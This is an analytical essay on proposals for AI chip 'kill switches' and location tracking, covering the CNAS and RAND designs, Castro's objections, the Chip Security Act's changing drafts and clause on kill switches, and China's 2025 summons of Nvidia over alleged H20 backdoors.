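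The rogue-AI reading persisted in Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), which called the CNAS chip "the proposed ultimate kill switch" after listing tools for halting AI agents, such as an "Agent Kill Switch" from a Salesforce company. The agents' operator controls that product, whereas a chip licence gives control to an outsider. Axios did not mention export controls in connection with the CNAS design. It also wrote that countries "with access to these chips" would need to coordinate, but CNAS had meant the few allied countries that make up the supply chain.

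### Castro's argument on behalf of buyers

Castro put "kill switches" in quotation marks in the title of a March 2024 article for the Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, and applied the term to the RAND and CNAS papers. The article does not mention a rogue AI. He argued that the mechanisms would impose costs on American chipmakers, that users at home and abroad would fear a unilateral shutdown by the US government, and that Washington would never tolerate the same demand from another country. He concluded that policymakers should reject the proposals outright to avoid giving them "even a veneer of legitimacy".

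The "kill switch" label fits most of what Castro was attacking, because both papers propose licences that somebody could refuse to renew. It does not fit the "fixed set" half of RAND's proposal. Castro thought that half less controversial, but he rejects it along with the rest in his title and conclusion.

He gives no figure for the cost, but CNAS and Rohlf provide some support for his view. CNAS's estimate of the development time implies some expense, and Rohlf points out that on-chip security circuits take up space that could hold more processor cores. Firmware would be cheaper, but Rohlf thought it would be open to the usual software flaws. A chip with the mechanism would therefore probably cost more to make or perform slightly worse.

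It is harder to say whether this would make American firms less competitive. Castro in effect compares a chip that has the mechanism with one that lacks it, in a market where Nvidia may sell either. RAND and CNAS were considering sales that export controls would otherwise forbid or restrict. If, for example, a chipmaker sold 90,000 chips a year in open markets, and adding the mechanism won it permission to sell another 10,000 elsewhere at the same profit per chip, it would lose overall only if rivals took more than 10,000 of its existing sales, or about 11%. Neither Castro nor the CNAS summary estimates the sales gained or lost. Losses on this scale seem unlikely in the short run, because so few firms could make comparable chips in 2024, but they might become plausible over a decade.

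Castro's argument is stronger on who would bear the cost. CNAS wanted its security module in every high-performance data-centre chip, so a German company that could already buy chips freely would get the module but no new access. Castro says that such features add no value for customers. That is too strong for the module as a whole, which would also ensure that owners install security patches. In a working paper that December, CNAS (2024) gave the more familiar example of Apple's Secure Enclave, the security module in iPhones and MacBooks, which helps deter theft by allowing only legitimate firmware and operating systems to run. But a chipmaker could provide these benefits without an operating licence, and it is hard to see what the licence itself would offer a buyer who needed no exemption.

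The texts largely support Castro's concern about unilateral shutdown. RAND named the US government as a possible issuer of licences. CNAS recommended coordination with Britain and the European Union, and talks with Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan that might lead to new multilateral controls. Such talks could give allies some influence over the standards, but the CNAS summary does not give them a vote on whether to renew a particular company's licence. Even allied buyers who needed no licence at first would own chips that could require one under a later administration.

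Neither organisation seems to have answered Castro directly. CNAS came closest in its December working paper, where it granted that HEMs include "both desirable and undesirable possibilities" and denied that offline licensing implied a remote shutdown at will. The concession fairly answers anyone who would reject every HEM, but the denial does not address Castro's point, since he had correctly described the mechanism as a refusal of further licences.

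Some later evidence supports his prediction about foreign buyers. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, cites a July 2025 episode in which a Chinese regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. The regulator relied on claims, which it attributed to American experts, that such chips could be tracked or remotely disabled. CSIS thinks suppliers in countries such as France, Germany and Israel could gain if buyers come to associate American chips with enforcement. The episode suggests that talk of disabling chips can alone cause trouble for a seller. It is weaker evidence about allies, because China is the main target of the controls and has its own reasons to discourage purchases from Nvidia.

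Kellerman, in *This Chip will Self-Destruct*, later put the same objection in terms of power, just before a section headed "Kill Switch". He was responding to a working paper in which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang recommended location tracking and other firmware mechanisms to keep AI chips from rogue actors. Kellerman saw this as "an enormous transfer of power to one actor: America". That description fits remote disabling much better than tracking, but he treats the two together.

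The reversal test is the most persuasive part of Castro's article. He lists American complaints about TikTok and Chinese-made drones, connected vehicles and port cranes. The vehicles and cranes are the closest parallels because the Biden administration had raised the possibility that China could access them remotely or disable them. A defender of HEMs could reply that Washington feared a hidden capability in a rival's products, whereas CNAS had published its design and ruled out secret monitoring. That difference is real but probably not sufficient. It is hard to imagine an American port buying Chinese cranes that needed a periodic licence from Beijing, even if the requirement were fully disclosed. Companies that want the most powerful AI chips also have fewer suppliers to choose from than a port buying cranes does.

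The test supports a narrower conclusion than Castro's. It gives good reason to expect resentment and to doubt that Washington could defend the arrangement as a principle for everyone. But it does not show that the policy would fail, since governments often insist on things they would not accept from others, as with export controls.

Castro and CNAS agreed more than the title suggests. Castro thought export controls were a dubious policy that diverts revenue to foreign competitors and is unlikely to hold China back, given its existing stock of chips and growing domestic industry. CNAS also called the controls "lackluster" as a stand-alone solution. It hoped that better enforcement on the chip would allow narrower controls, while Castro expected on-chip enforcement to add to the burden of the existing ones. The CNAS recommendations left the government free to narrow the controls or just add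 to them, so buyers would have had to trust it to narrow them.

### "Bricked" chips in 2025

In May 2025 Reuters reported that Bill Foster, an Illinois congressman, was planning a bill on chip smuggling. The bill would direct regulators to write rules for tracking chips after export and for preventing chips from booting up if they were not properly licensed. Several technology sites based stories on this report. Tom's Hardware emphasized the tracking in its headline, *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*. HotHardware's headline began *US Bill Aims To Crack Down On Smuggling NVIDIA's AI Chips* and ended with "Boot Locks", and its article said the bill would require "a kill switch of sorts".

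A PC Gamer headline combined tracking with disabling: "One US politician wants to add trackers to Nvidia's GPUs so they can be ...". Bricking a device makes it unusable, often permanently, but under Foster's plan as Reuters described it, a chip would not start without a proper licence and could presumably start again with a valid one. The reference to China is also inexact, because the plan would stop an unlicensed chip from booting even in Malaysia, for example, and would let a chip licensed for China boot.

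The word "so" in the headline also implies something Reuters had not reported, that the tracker would trigger the shut-off, as in region locking. Reuters had described tracking and boot prevention as separate subjects for regulation. The text of the PC Gamer article includes doubts about disablement that the headline leaves out. It reports Foster's view that the technology for tracking already existed, "even if not the disablement", and its writer found it hard to imagine a form of remote disablement that nobody could get around.

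Coverage shifted to location tracking when lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act later that month. Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025) described the House version as requiring technology to verify where chips are. TechRadar's *Congress wants geotracking tech in high-end GPUs* and PC Gamer's coverage of the Senate version both used the term "geotracking". PC Gamer had run its story about bricked chips only a week earlier. The Wire China's *To Track or Not to Track* also focused on location, and Wccftech said the bill would force firms like Nvidia to track where the users of their chips are.

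"Kill switch" had therefore not become the default name for AI chip governance by the middle of 2025. Most of these reporters described tracking bills as being about tracking, and kept "kill switch", "bricked" or "boot locks" for plans to disable chips. By then, both supporters and opponents of disabling chips commonly used the term or something close to it. Nvidia wrote in a blog post against such features that "kill switches and built-in backdoors" create single points of failure, while the engineers who proposed spreading authorisation checks across a chip called their own design an off-switch.

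## Does the Chip Security Act require a kill switch?

In early May 2025, Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat, described to Reuters a plan to track exported chips and use a kill switch to keep unlicensed ones from booting. The Chip Security Act, which he helped introduce in the House ten days later, would have made only the tracking mandatory from the start. It would also have required the Commerce Department to study ways of modifying smuggled chips and to mandate any it judged appropriate. Since July 2025, drafts of the bill have included a clause stating that nothing in the Act directs the department to require a kill switch. The clause does not forbid the department from requiring one, although some supporters call it a ban.

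### From a boot lock to a study

Foster was much less definite about the boot lock than about tracking. In Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025), he said tracking technology was readily available and much of it was already in Nvidia's chips, and independent experts agreed. The boot lock would be more complex, and he said only that it was time to start asking chip companies, "How would you actually implement this?" The two leaders of the House select committee on China, John Moolenaar and Raja Krishnamoorthi, endorsed location tracking, but neither mentioned a boot lock in the remarks Reuters printed.

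Tim Fist, who co-wrote the CNAS proposal, told Reuters that even knowing which country a chip was in would help the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls. BIS could separate the chips that smugglers had very probably not touched from those worth investigating. This tracking gives investigators leads, whereas a boot lock would stop the chip whether or not anyone investigated.

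Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced the U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025) on 8 May. Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the House version a week later, with Foster as a co-lead. Huizenga's *Chip Security Act* (2025) would have given the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on advanced AI chips before export. Within a year, the department would also have had to assess possible "secondary" mechanisms. These included "workload verification methods", which check what a chip is computing, and "methods to modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips. If the department judged any mechanism appropriate, it would have had to require exported chips to include it within two years of finishing the assessment.

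Modifying a chip's functionality could mean slowing it, locking it to a region or keeping it from booting. The bill therefore kept Foster's second aim as a subject for study, followed by a conditional mandate. The restriction to illicitly acquired chips is a limited safeguard because a chip cannot detect that its buyer is a smuggler. Manufacturers would have to build the mechanism into every exported chip, so it could affect honest owners too. The bill also let the department choose secondary mechanisms to serve "any national security or foreign policy objective", including objectives unrelated to smuggling.

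The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* said the additional mechanisms would check what a chip was computing, slow it down or act as a kill switch. This fairly describes what the study could have led to, although the department could also have concluded that chips needed nothing more. Reuters's story on the House bill mentioned only location verification, which was accurate for the immediate requirement but left out that a way of disabling chips might follow.

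### How the text changed

The words "kill switch" entered the House text within two months of its introduction. They do not appear in the bill of May 2025, but they do appear in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a marked-up draft dated 15 July. (ANS stands for "amendment in the nature of a substitute", which replaces the whole text of a bill.)

The drafters evidently removed the study of ways to modify functionality at the same time, along with workload verification. Both are absent from Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025), a clean draft from late August that he prepared for the previous year's defence bill. The draft also replaced the goal of preventing and hindering unauthorised use with that of detecting diversion. "Chip security mechanism" had been an open-ended term for almost any software, hardware or physical measure,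 and the draft added examples, including pings, on-site audits, and certifications by an American company that controls the chips. Having an inspector check serial numbers in a data centre would therefore count as a chip security mechanism, although the inspector could only report a missing chip and couldn't turn it off.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42 to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to American Compass, a conservative think tank. In the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), the chairman, Brian Mast, presented it purely as a measure against smuggling. The committee's version no longer specifically required location verification, but called for a mechanism that "enables reliable verification of whether the product has been illegally diverted". The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), in *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), interpreted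 this to include audits, legal attestations or location trackers, and expected BIS to need ten more employees at a cost of $12 million through 2031.

Under the committee's text, the department could have accepted audits alone, but supporters sometimes still described the bill as requiring technology. The day before the vote, FDD Action's *Action Alert* (2026) urged members to back a bill that would make chip manufacturers implement "technical security measures". American Compass later described it as requiring "location verification technology".

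Huizenga offered a further version, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), on 28 June 2026 for the defence bill for fiscal year 2027. It gives the department more discretion than the committee's version. The department would first send Congress recommendations within 210 days, and the main requirement would apply only as far as it was consistent with them. The department could also waive the requirements if they burdened American competitiveness too heavily and the department's other powers had not solved the problem.

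| | As introduced, May 2025 | Draft substitute, July 2025 | Committee version, March 2026 | Defence bill text, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What exported chips need | Location verification | Location verification, by a wider range of means | A way to verify whether someone has diverted the chip | The same, to the extent consistent with the department's recommendations |
| Deadline after enactment | 180 days | One year | One year | One year |
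| Study of ways to modify smuggled chips | Yes | Evidently struck out | Probably no | No |
| Further mechanisms that the department finds appropriate | It must require them | It must require them | It may require them | It may require them |
| Clause on kill switches | No | Yes | Probably yes | Yes |

The "probably" entries for March rest on the drafts from before and after the committee's vote, which agree on both points.

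None of the mechanisms that these texts give as examples can stop or slow a chip. The committee's version would require a report to BIS whenever a mechanism still could not confirm, after a reasonable time for checks or repairs, that a chip had not gone to a forbidden destination. An owner with a broken network connection would face questions, but the chips would keep working. Under the June text, the final rule "may include" this reporting requirement but need not.

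### Why the clause is not a ban

Under the clause in the June 2026 text, nothing in the section "may be construed to direct the Secretary [of Commerce] to" require a mechanism that "may hinder the capability or functionality" of a covered chip, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Such a geofencing mechanism would be a form of region locking. "Hinder" is broad enough to cover a complete shut-off, a cap on networking, or a licensing scheme that cut an unlicensed chip to 1% of its normal performance.

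Under the clause, the Act does not order the Secretary to require a kill switch, but it does not forbid the Secretary from requiring one either. A ban would need different wording, such as a statement that the Secretary may not require a kill switch. Congress could go further and forbid companies to export chips that contain one. The clause as written would still let a chipmaker add a kill switch voluntarily.

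The clause applies to every chip security mechanism under the section, including the secondary mechanisms that later drafts call "enhanced". How much it protects buyers from those mechanisms depends on whether the department must require them or only may. In the 2025 drafts, the department "shall" require the enhancements it had settled on. If it had settled on a kill switch, the clause would have cancelled the duty to require it. The department would then arguably have had no power under the Act to require one, because those drafts gave it no separate permission to require enhancements. In the 2026 versions, the department "may" require them. Read literally, the clause leaves that permission intact, because a permission does not direct anyone to do anything. The change from "shall" to "may" therefore weakened the bill's assurance about kill switches, even though it made the bill less demanding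 for chipmakers.

A chipmaker challenging such a rule in court could reasonably argue that Congress named kill switches for a reason, and that the clause would be pointless if the Secretary could require one anyway. But the clause would still have a purpose, because the department must require a mechanism that gives "reliable verification", and without the clause somebody might argue that this obliged it to require a geofence. It is hard to say which argument would win. A sponsor could settle the question by writing that the Secretary "may not" require a kill switch.

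Under the June text, a kill switch could become compulsory only slowly. The department would have to assess "any other method" it thinks appropriate for preventing unauthorised chip use, and offline licensing would fit that description. It would also have to consult the public, study the effect on performance and the risk of new vulnerabilities, and give priority to reducing cybersecurity risk. If the Act became law on 31 December 2026, the first assessment would be due by the end of 2028, and a requirement could follow as late as the end of 2030. The department would then repeat the assessment every year for three years, so a mechanism identified only in the last one might not become compulsory until the end of 2033.

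Another item in the same list preserves the department's other enforcement powers under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. If the department can already require a shut-off as a condition of an export licence, the Chip Security Act would not remove that power. The list also excludes chips in the United States, which the CNAS proposal would have covered.

### Where the bill stood in December 2026

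The Chip Security Act was not yet law in early December 2026. Its best chance of becoming law was as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. In July, *Tech* (2026), from the Office of Senator Banks, reported that the Senate manager's amendment, a package of additions to that bill, would include the Chip Security Act and two other bills on China's access to chips and chipmaking equipment. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported the same plan and the Chinese embassy's objections.

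By mid-October the full House had passed its defence bill, while the Senate's had cleared only the Armed Services Committee, as Cooper and Burke noted in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (2026). According to Semafor, the White House opposed the three chip bills. On 3 December, however, they appeared to gain an important supporter in Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) relays a Politico report that he had for the first time signalled support for a slate of bills restricting chip sales to China, which presumably includes the Chip Security Act. The two chambers still had to agree on a final text, so the words "direct", "may" and "shall" could change again.

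### The claim that the Act "explicitly forbids" kill switches

The strongest claims for the clause come from the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the advocacy arm of a nonprofit that works on risks from AI. The fund's *The Chip Security Act* lists myths and facts. The first myth is that the Act "requires a security backdoor, kill switch, or spyware", and the fund replies that the Act "explicitly forbids these mechanisms". A few lines later, the fund quotes the clause and correctly introduces it as a limit on what anyone may construe the Act to require. Such a limit does not forbid the mechanisms, and the fund could have answered the myth by saying only that the Act does not require them.

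The fund's closing summary, that the Act "bans backdoors, kill switches, and spyware", is even harder to defend. The clause names kill switches and geofencing but not backdoors. Backdoors would probably still fall under its separate reference to mechanisms that undermine a chip's cybersecurity (the June 2026 text narrows this to those that "meaningfully" do so). The clause has no equivalent provision for spyware. The closest text is only an instruction to prioritise confidentiality when developing the enhanced mechanisms.

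The fund is more accurate about pings. It says that ping software could not slow a chip or shut it off, and that a chip would keep working even after someone moved it to another country. This is true of pings timed by a server, but they are only one of the mechanisms the department could choose, so the point does not settle what the Act allows.

The fund also calls concerns about government surveillance "unfounded", because companies would hold the location data and notify the authorities only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. None of the House drafts requires a live feed to the government, but from the start they would have let the Secretary verify where each exported chip is and keep a record of its location and current user. Such a register is not spyware, because it is openly disclosed, but it gives the government more access than the fund's description suggests,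 and a foreign data-centre company might reasonably object to it.

The fund argues that pings are not a backdoor, and quotes Nvidia, a leading opponent of such mandates, as saying that "software features, controlled by the user, are not hardware backdoors". The fund leaves out the first word of Nvidia's sentence, which was "optional". Nvidia has built its own location software, which Slashdot's *Nvidia Builds Location Verification Tech*, relaying a Reuters report, describes as "an optional software tool that customers install". If the department made pings a condition of export, Nvidia's remark would not apply, because the owner might still install and run the software but could not switch it off without breaking the rules or at least attracting an investigation.

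The June 2026 text lets the department decide which mechanisms are acceptable and vary them by region and by company. A defender of the fund could cite alternatives such as audits, but a buyer in a country with a smuggling problem might get only one option. The fund did not need the quotation, because an openly disclosed ping is not a backdoor in the usual sense, whether or not it is compulsory.

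### Other assessments

CSIS came closer to the text but made a similar mistake. It wrote that the draft avoids language suggesting mandatory kill switches, which is correct in substance, although the clause does use the term. It also described the draft as "prohibiting" features that could degrade cybersecurity or disable a chip without due process. The House drafts of July and August 2025 contain no such prohibition and do not mention due process in connection with disabling chips. A buyer who relied on this description might expect a hearing before any shut-off, but those drafts do not guarantee one.

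The Foundation for American Innovation, a technology policy group that supports the bill, was more careful. Its paper *The Chip Security Act* warned that opponents might misrepresent the bill as "calling for" GPS tracking, geofencing or kill switches. No draft since July 2025 has called for any of these. The bill as introduced did not literally call for them either, although it invited the department to consider something very similar.

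Heritage Action, the advocacy arm of the conservative Heritage Foundation, judged the bill by its effect on competition with China. With American Compass and the Foundation for American Innovation, it wrote to House leaders demanding that the final defence bill include all three "urgently needed bills". In the letter, which Semafor quoted, they called it "dangerous and shortsighted" to let adversaries buy the chips and tools they need to challenge American dominance. This argument for enforcing export controls would apply about equally to a bill with a kill switch and one without.

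Some critics also thought the bill too weak. Rehman (2026) compared the committee's version with the original in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, a post on LessWrong, a forum where many people discuss the dangers of advanced AI, and found the deadlines far too long. Location checks were originally due within 180 days but could now take a year, and enhanced mechanisms might not arrive for about four years. Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, assumes that industry pressure caused the delays. The post does not mention kill switches.

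Rehman's best point is that an owner who knows the date of one of the bill's "periodic" audits can move incriminating equipment, or bring missing chips back, before the inspectors arrive. In the CNAS example, a smuggler fooled inspectors in Malaysia and then moved the chips on, which shows how little a predictable visit proves. The department could fix this in its regulations by requiring random or short-notice visits, which the word "periodic" doesn't rule out. Rehman also wants the register of chip locations and users to be compulsory, partly because it could later help verify an international treaty on AI. That would make the Act more intrusive, but it would not give anybody a way to switch a chip off.

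### Foster's plan for operating licences

Foster continued to pursue the boot lock, telling MIT Technology Review in November 2026 that he intended to introduce stricter legislation the following year. The bill would require licences to operate advanced AI chips, and a chip could not connect until someone had verified its licence. Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) and Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) both summarise the interview.

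The export licences that BIS already issues let a company ship a chip, but refusing a later licence does nothing to a chip that has already arrived. An operating licence would govern whether the chip may run, or at least whether it may connect to other machines. Foster's outline leaves open who would issue the licences, whether they would expire and what "connect" covers. If a chip's licence were checked only at installation, the rule would keep smuggled chips from starting work, but nobody could use it to stop a chip that had already passed. If licences expired, a chip would stop working unless its licence was renewed, which would make the rule a kill switch much like the ones CNAS and RAND proposed in 2024. If "connect" meant only connecting to other chips, an unlicensed chip could still work alone, which would be a milder restriction than the boot lock Foster described in 2025.

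Foster's plan helps both sides in the argument over the Chip Security Act. It is some evidence against critics who say the bill already requires operating licences, since Foster would hardly need another bill if he thought so. But a foreign buyer who suspects that tracking is a first step towards disabling chips can now point out that one of the bill's leading sponsors wanted both in 2025 and still does. Foster is only one sponsor, and he is a Democrat, while the lead sponsor in his chamber is a Republican whose own drafts state that they are not an instruction to require a kill switch. Still, Foster seems to think the political climate is becoming more favourable to his plan. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had just resigned amid reports about a Singaporean company under investigation for smuggling chips to China, and Foster expected "a lot of political pressure" on companies to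 verify where their chips are.

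## Why did Chinese officials suspect a backdoor?

On 31 July 2025, twelve weeks after Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in the H20. Nvidia had designed this data-centre chip for the Chinese market, with less computing power than the H100 to comply with US export rules. The CAC was right that American lawmakers wanted exported chips to be trackable. Its claim that the technology for shutting chips down remotely was ready had less support, and it published no evidence that the H20 contained such technology. Chinese officials probably did worry about American control over their chips, but they also had commercial and diplomatic reasons to say so when they did.

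### What the regulator alleged

*China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025), from Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, translates the one-paragraph notice in full. The CAC said that serious security problems with Nvidia's chips had recently come to light. It added that US lawmakers had called for exported chips to carry "tracking and location" features, and that American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's "tracking and location" and "remote shutdown" technologies were already mature. It told Nvidia to explain the "vulnerabilities and backdoors" in the H20 and submit supporting materials.

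The CAC cited no document and no test of an H20. It did not name the experts either, as heise's *Nvidia's response to China* pointed out. The official English version was more cautious than the Chinese one. In Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025), the chips "have been alleged to pose" serious risks, whereas in Geopolitechs' translation of the Chinese, they "have been exposed" as having them.

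The CAC summoned Nvidia under China's laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information, each of which lets officials call in a company when they find a significant risk. A summons is not normally a penalty. Geopolitechs puts the largest likely fine at 500,000 yuan, or about $70,000, a negligible sum for Nvidia. A formal cybersecurity review would have been much more serious. The CAC began a review of Micron, an American maker of memory chips, in March 2023, and Micron failed it less than two months later. Some operators of critical infrastructure then had to remove Micron's products, and many other Chinese firms became wary of buying them.

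Nvidia had not reached that stage. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration opened investigation into Nvidia regarding chip security features* (2025) calls the summons a "formal investigation", but according to Geopolitechs, Chinese officials had not even used the words "cybersecurity review". On the evening of the summons, Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. CLAWS's *NVIDIAs H20 Chips and China* (2025), a brief from an Indian military think tank, notes that little is known about what Nvidia's representatives told the regulator.

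### Three claims that the coverage merged

Much of the coverage conflated three claims: that lawmakers had proposed tracking, that the technology for tracking and remote shutdown was mature, and that the H20 already contained it.

The claim about lawmakers is correct. The CAC could have better supported a worry about remote shutdown by citing Foster's boot lock or the study of ways to modify smuggled chips that the House bill originally included, rather than anonymous experts. The White House had also shown an interest in tracking when its AI Action Plan, published the week before the summons, recommended exploring location verification "to ensure that the chips are not in countries of concern".

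The claim about maturity is about half right. Developers had already demonstrated a rudimentary form of ping-based location verification on H100s. Foster later told MIT Technology Review that when he discussed tracking with Nvidia's representatives, their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this", according to a summary of the interview in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). But in March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

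Remote shutdown was much less advanced, and by Ansari's account it still lacked a working prototype in April 2026. But the 2024 proposals make the CAC's wording easier to understand. CNAS had written that chips from Nvidia and other leading firms already had many of the features that on-chip governance would need, and Petrie had described a licensing scheme that used only firmware. Someone who read those passages quickly might well have concluded that the technology was mature, although CNAS had also written that properly hardened hardware still had to be developed.

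There is no public evidence that the H20 already contained a tracker or a shut-off, as CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips* noted. The bill is also unlikely to have put one there, because Congress had not passed it and Nvidia had designed the H20 long before anyone introduced it. Only a later change, such as a firmware update, could have added a feature in response to the bill.

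The CAC demanded an explanation of the backdoor risk in the H20. It did not quite say that the chip had a backdoor, although its opening sentence and the phrase "vulnerabilities and backdoors in the H20" strongly implied that it did. Many reports removed the ambiguity. Schneier (2025), in *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*, wrote that the government had accused Nvidia of "inserting a backdoor". heise wrote that the CAC had accused the company of building in kill switches, and CPO Magazine wrote that unnamed experts had told the agency the H20 line could be disabled remotely. In the CAC's notice, the experts were describing the state of Nvidia's technology, not the contents of a particular product.

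Some reports also exaggerated the American proposals. All About Industries' *Why business with China is becoming more challenging* described a US bill "mandating the installation of backdoors", but no version of the Chip Security Act has mandated them. Hürriyet Daily News' *Nvidia says its AI chips have no ‘kill switches and backdoors’* was more faithful to the notice, reporting a claim that Nvidia had mature tracking and shutdown technologies.

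### How Chinese writers described the proposals

Official warnings began before the summons. On 21 July the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, posted an article about backdoors in foreign chips, smart devices and software. It warned that manufacturers could send a signal to turn on a camera or microphone, or to collect data and send it back. These spyware concerns apply much more to phones than to the H20, which has no camera or microphone. The ministry recommended domestic chips and operating systems for people in sensitive positions.

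The most detailed technical argument in the August coverage appeared in *警惕!芯片安装“后门”,招数不少* (roughly, "Beware! There are many ways to install 'backdoors' in chips"), which 马 and 武 (2025) wrote for the Chinese-language *Global Times*, a Communist Party newspaper. They cited the Chip Security Act, Foster's boot lock and the CAC's unnamed American experts, but no American research paper. They defined a hardware backdoor much as a Western engineer would, as malicious circuitry or code deliberately planted to bypass a device's normal security.

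Several of the designs in the article go beyond that definition. The threat intelligence centre at Qi An Xin, a Chinese security company, suggested that a hidden circuit could cut a chip's power on a remote command, push its voltage out of the stable range or change its clock speed. Another possibility was start-up code that checks the chip's location or authorisation and, if the check fails, stops the chip from booting or slows it down. This check is very close to region locking and offline licensing, which American researchers had proposed openly. In the Chinese account, it was a backdoor because someone would install it in secret.

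Zhou Hongyi, the founder of the security company 360, told the newspaper that a backdoor would be easier to add through software than hardware. A graphics chip's driver (the program a computer uses to control it) is complicated, and manufacturers update it often, so a customer would struggle to check every release. This is the article's most plausible technical argument because it explains how a chip that was clean at purchase could later acquire a shut-off. Petrie had suggested that governments could compel firmware updates for chips customers already owned, and 马 and 武 could have made a better case by citing him.

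Their historical examples are uneven. They quote Nvidia's statement that the Clipper chip was a mistake, but that episode concerned eavesdropping, not shutdowns. They also describe a hidden setting that a Russian security company found in Intel processors in 2017, which supposedly let American intelligence turn off Intel's management engine. The management engine is a small separate controller that some people suspect is itself a backdoor, so disabling it would reduce outside access to the computer and leave the main processor running.

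The wording also mattered. The Chip Security Act as introduced required "location verification", but the CAC used 追踪定位 ("tracking and positioning"), which sounds more like following someone. The German broadcaster DW, in *网信办约谈后 英伟达：芯片没有“后门”漏洞*, quoted the CAC's term but described the bill itself more literally.

| What Americans had proposed | Chinese wording | Effect of the wording |
|---|---|---|
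| Location verification | 追踪定位, "tracking and positioning" (the CAC) | Suggests continuous tracking |
| Location verification | 位置确认机制, "location confirmation mechanism" (DW) | Close to the bill |
| A boot lock for unlicensed chips | 远程阻止其启动, "remotely prevent it from starting" (马 and 武) | Adds "remotely", although a chip could check a stored licence by itself |
| Disabling a chip, by command or by lapse | 远程关闭, "remote shutdown" (the CAC) | Suggests an order from outside and leaves out expiring licences |

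The Chinese term for remote shutdown is narrower than the English "kill switch". It refers to shutting a chip off by command, which American researchers had worked out in much less detail than expiring licences.

State media in English tied the H20 to the bill more directly. CGTN's *Nvidia summoned by China's cyberspace watchdog over security risks* (2025) reported the lawmakers' calls for tracking alongside the allegations about Nvidia. Two weeks later the broadcaster published a commentary by Durdu (2025), in *Why the U.S. Chip Security Act raises alarms*, which presented the allegations from Chinese regulators as grounds for concern about the Act. The reasoning is somewhat circular, because the regulator had itself cited the lawmakers' proposals as grounds for suspecting the chip. (CGTN noted that the views were the author's own.)

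On 10 August, Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, said that the H20 was unsafe and could be open to remote control. It also complained that the chip was neither advanced nor environmentally friendly, and concluded, "As consumers, we certainly have the option not to buy it," according to The Standard's *Chinese state media says Nvidia H20 chips not safe for China*. The added complaint about the chip's electricity consumption suggests that the writers were not sure Washington could switch it off.

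Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026) focuses less on hidden features and describes a "dual-track" American strategy, in which Washington reviews chip exports more closely while selling other countries complete packages of American AI technology, along with American security standards. On this reading, even an openly disclosed chip rule would let the United States set terms for other countries. Denying that the chips have backdoors would not address this concern, which is close to Castro's objection about unilateral shutdown.

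American proposals clearly fed the suspicion, since the CAC cited the lawmakers' demands and *Global Times* cited Foster. The influence of the research papers is harder to establish. The unnamed experts could equally have been the CNAS authors or the independent experts who told Reuters in May that Nvidia's chips already had much of the technology for tracking. If they were the Reuters experts, somebody in Beijing had exaggerated a remark about tracking into a claim about remote shutdown.

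### Trade talks, domestic chips and security

The timing of the summons suggests it was a bargaining move. It came days after US–China trade talks in Stockholm and two weeks after Washington reversed its ban on H20 exports (Chen, 2025, *For Nvidia*). In September, Chinese regulators announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken the conditions of its purchase of Mellanox, a networking company, the same week that the two governments were holding trade talks (Chan, 2025, *Nvidia violated antimonopoly laws, China says*). But the governments met so often that summer that almost any action against Nvidia would have fallen close to a round of talks.

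Beijing also had a reason to disparage the H20. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had publicly said the chip was no longer advanced, and argued that selling it could slow the growth of Huawei, the leading Chinese supplier of AI chips. China's commerce ministry denied having asked for the ban to be lifted. By calling the H20 a security risk, Beijing could treat the sales as a favour to Nvidia rather than a US concession for which it might have to give something in return.

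Much of the evidence also fits a desire to promote domestic chips. The State Security article recommended them, and Yuyuan Tantian's complaints about performance and energy use have little to do with backdoors. The Daily Signal, a conservative American outlet, says Beijing had never before raised a security concern about any Nvidia product, and takes this as a sign of opportunism. But officials with sincere concerns might also have said nothing until 2025, because no earlier American bill had proposed putting trackers in exported chips. Geopolitechs thought the CAC's attention to location verification set this case apart from earlier ones.

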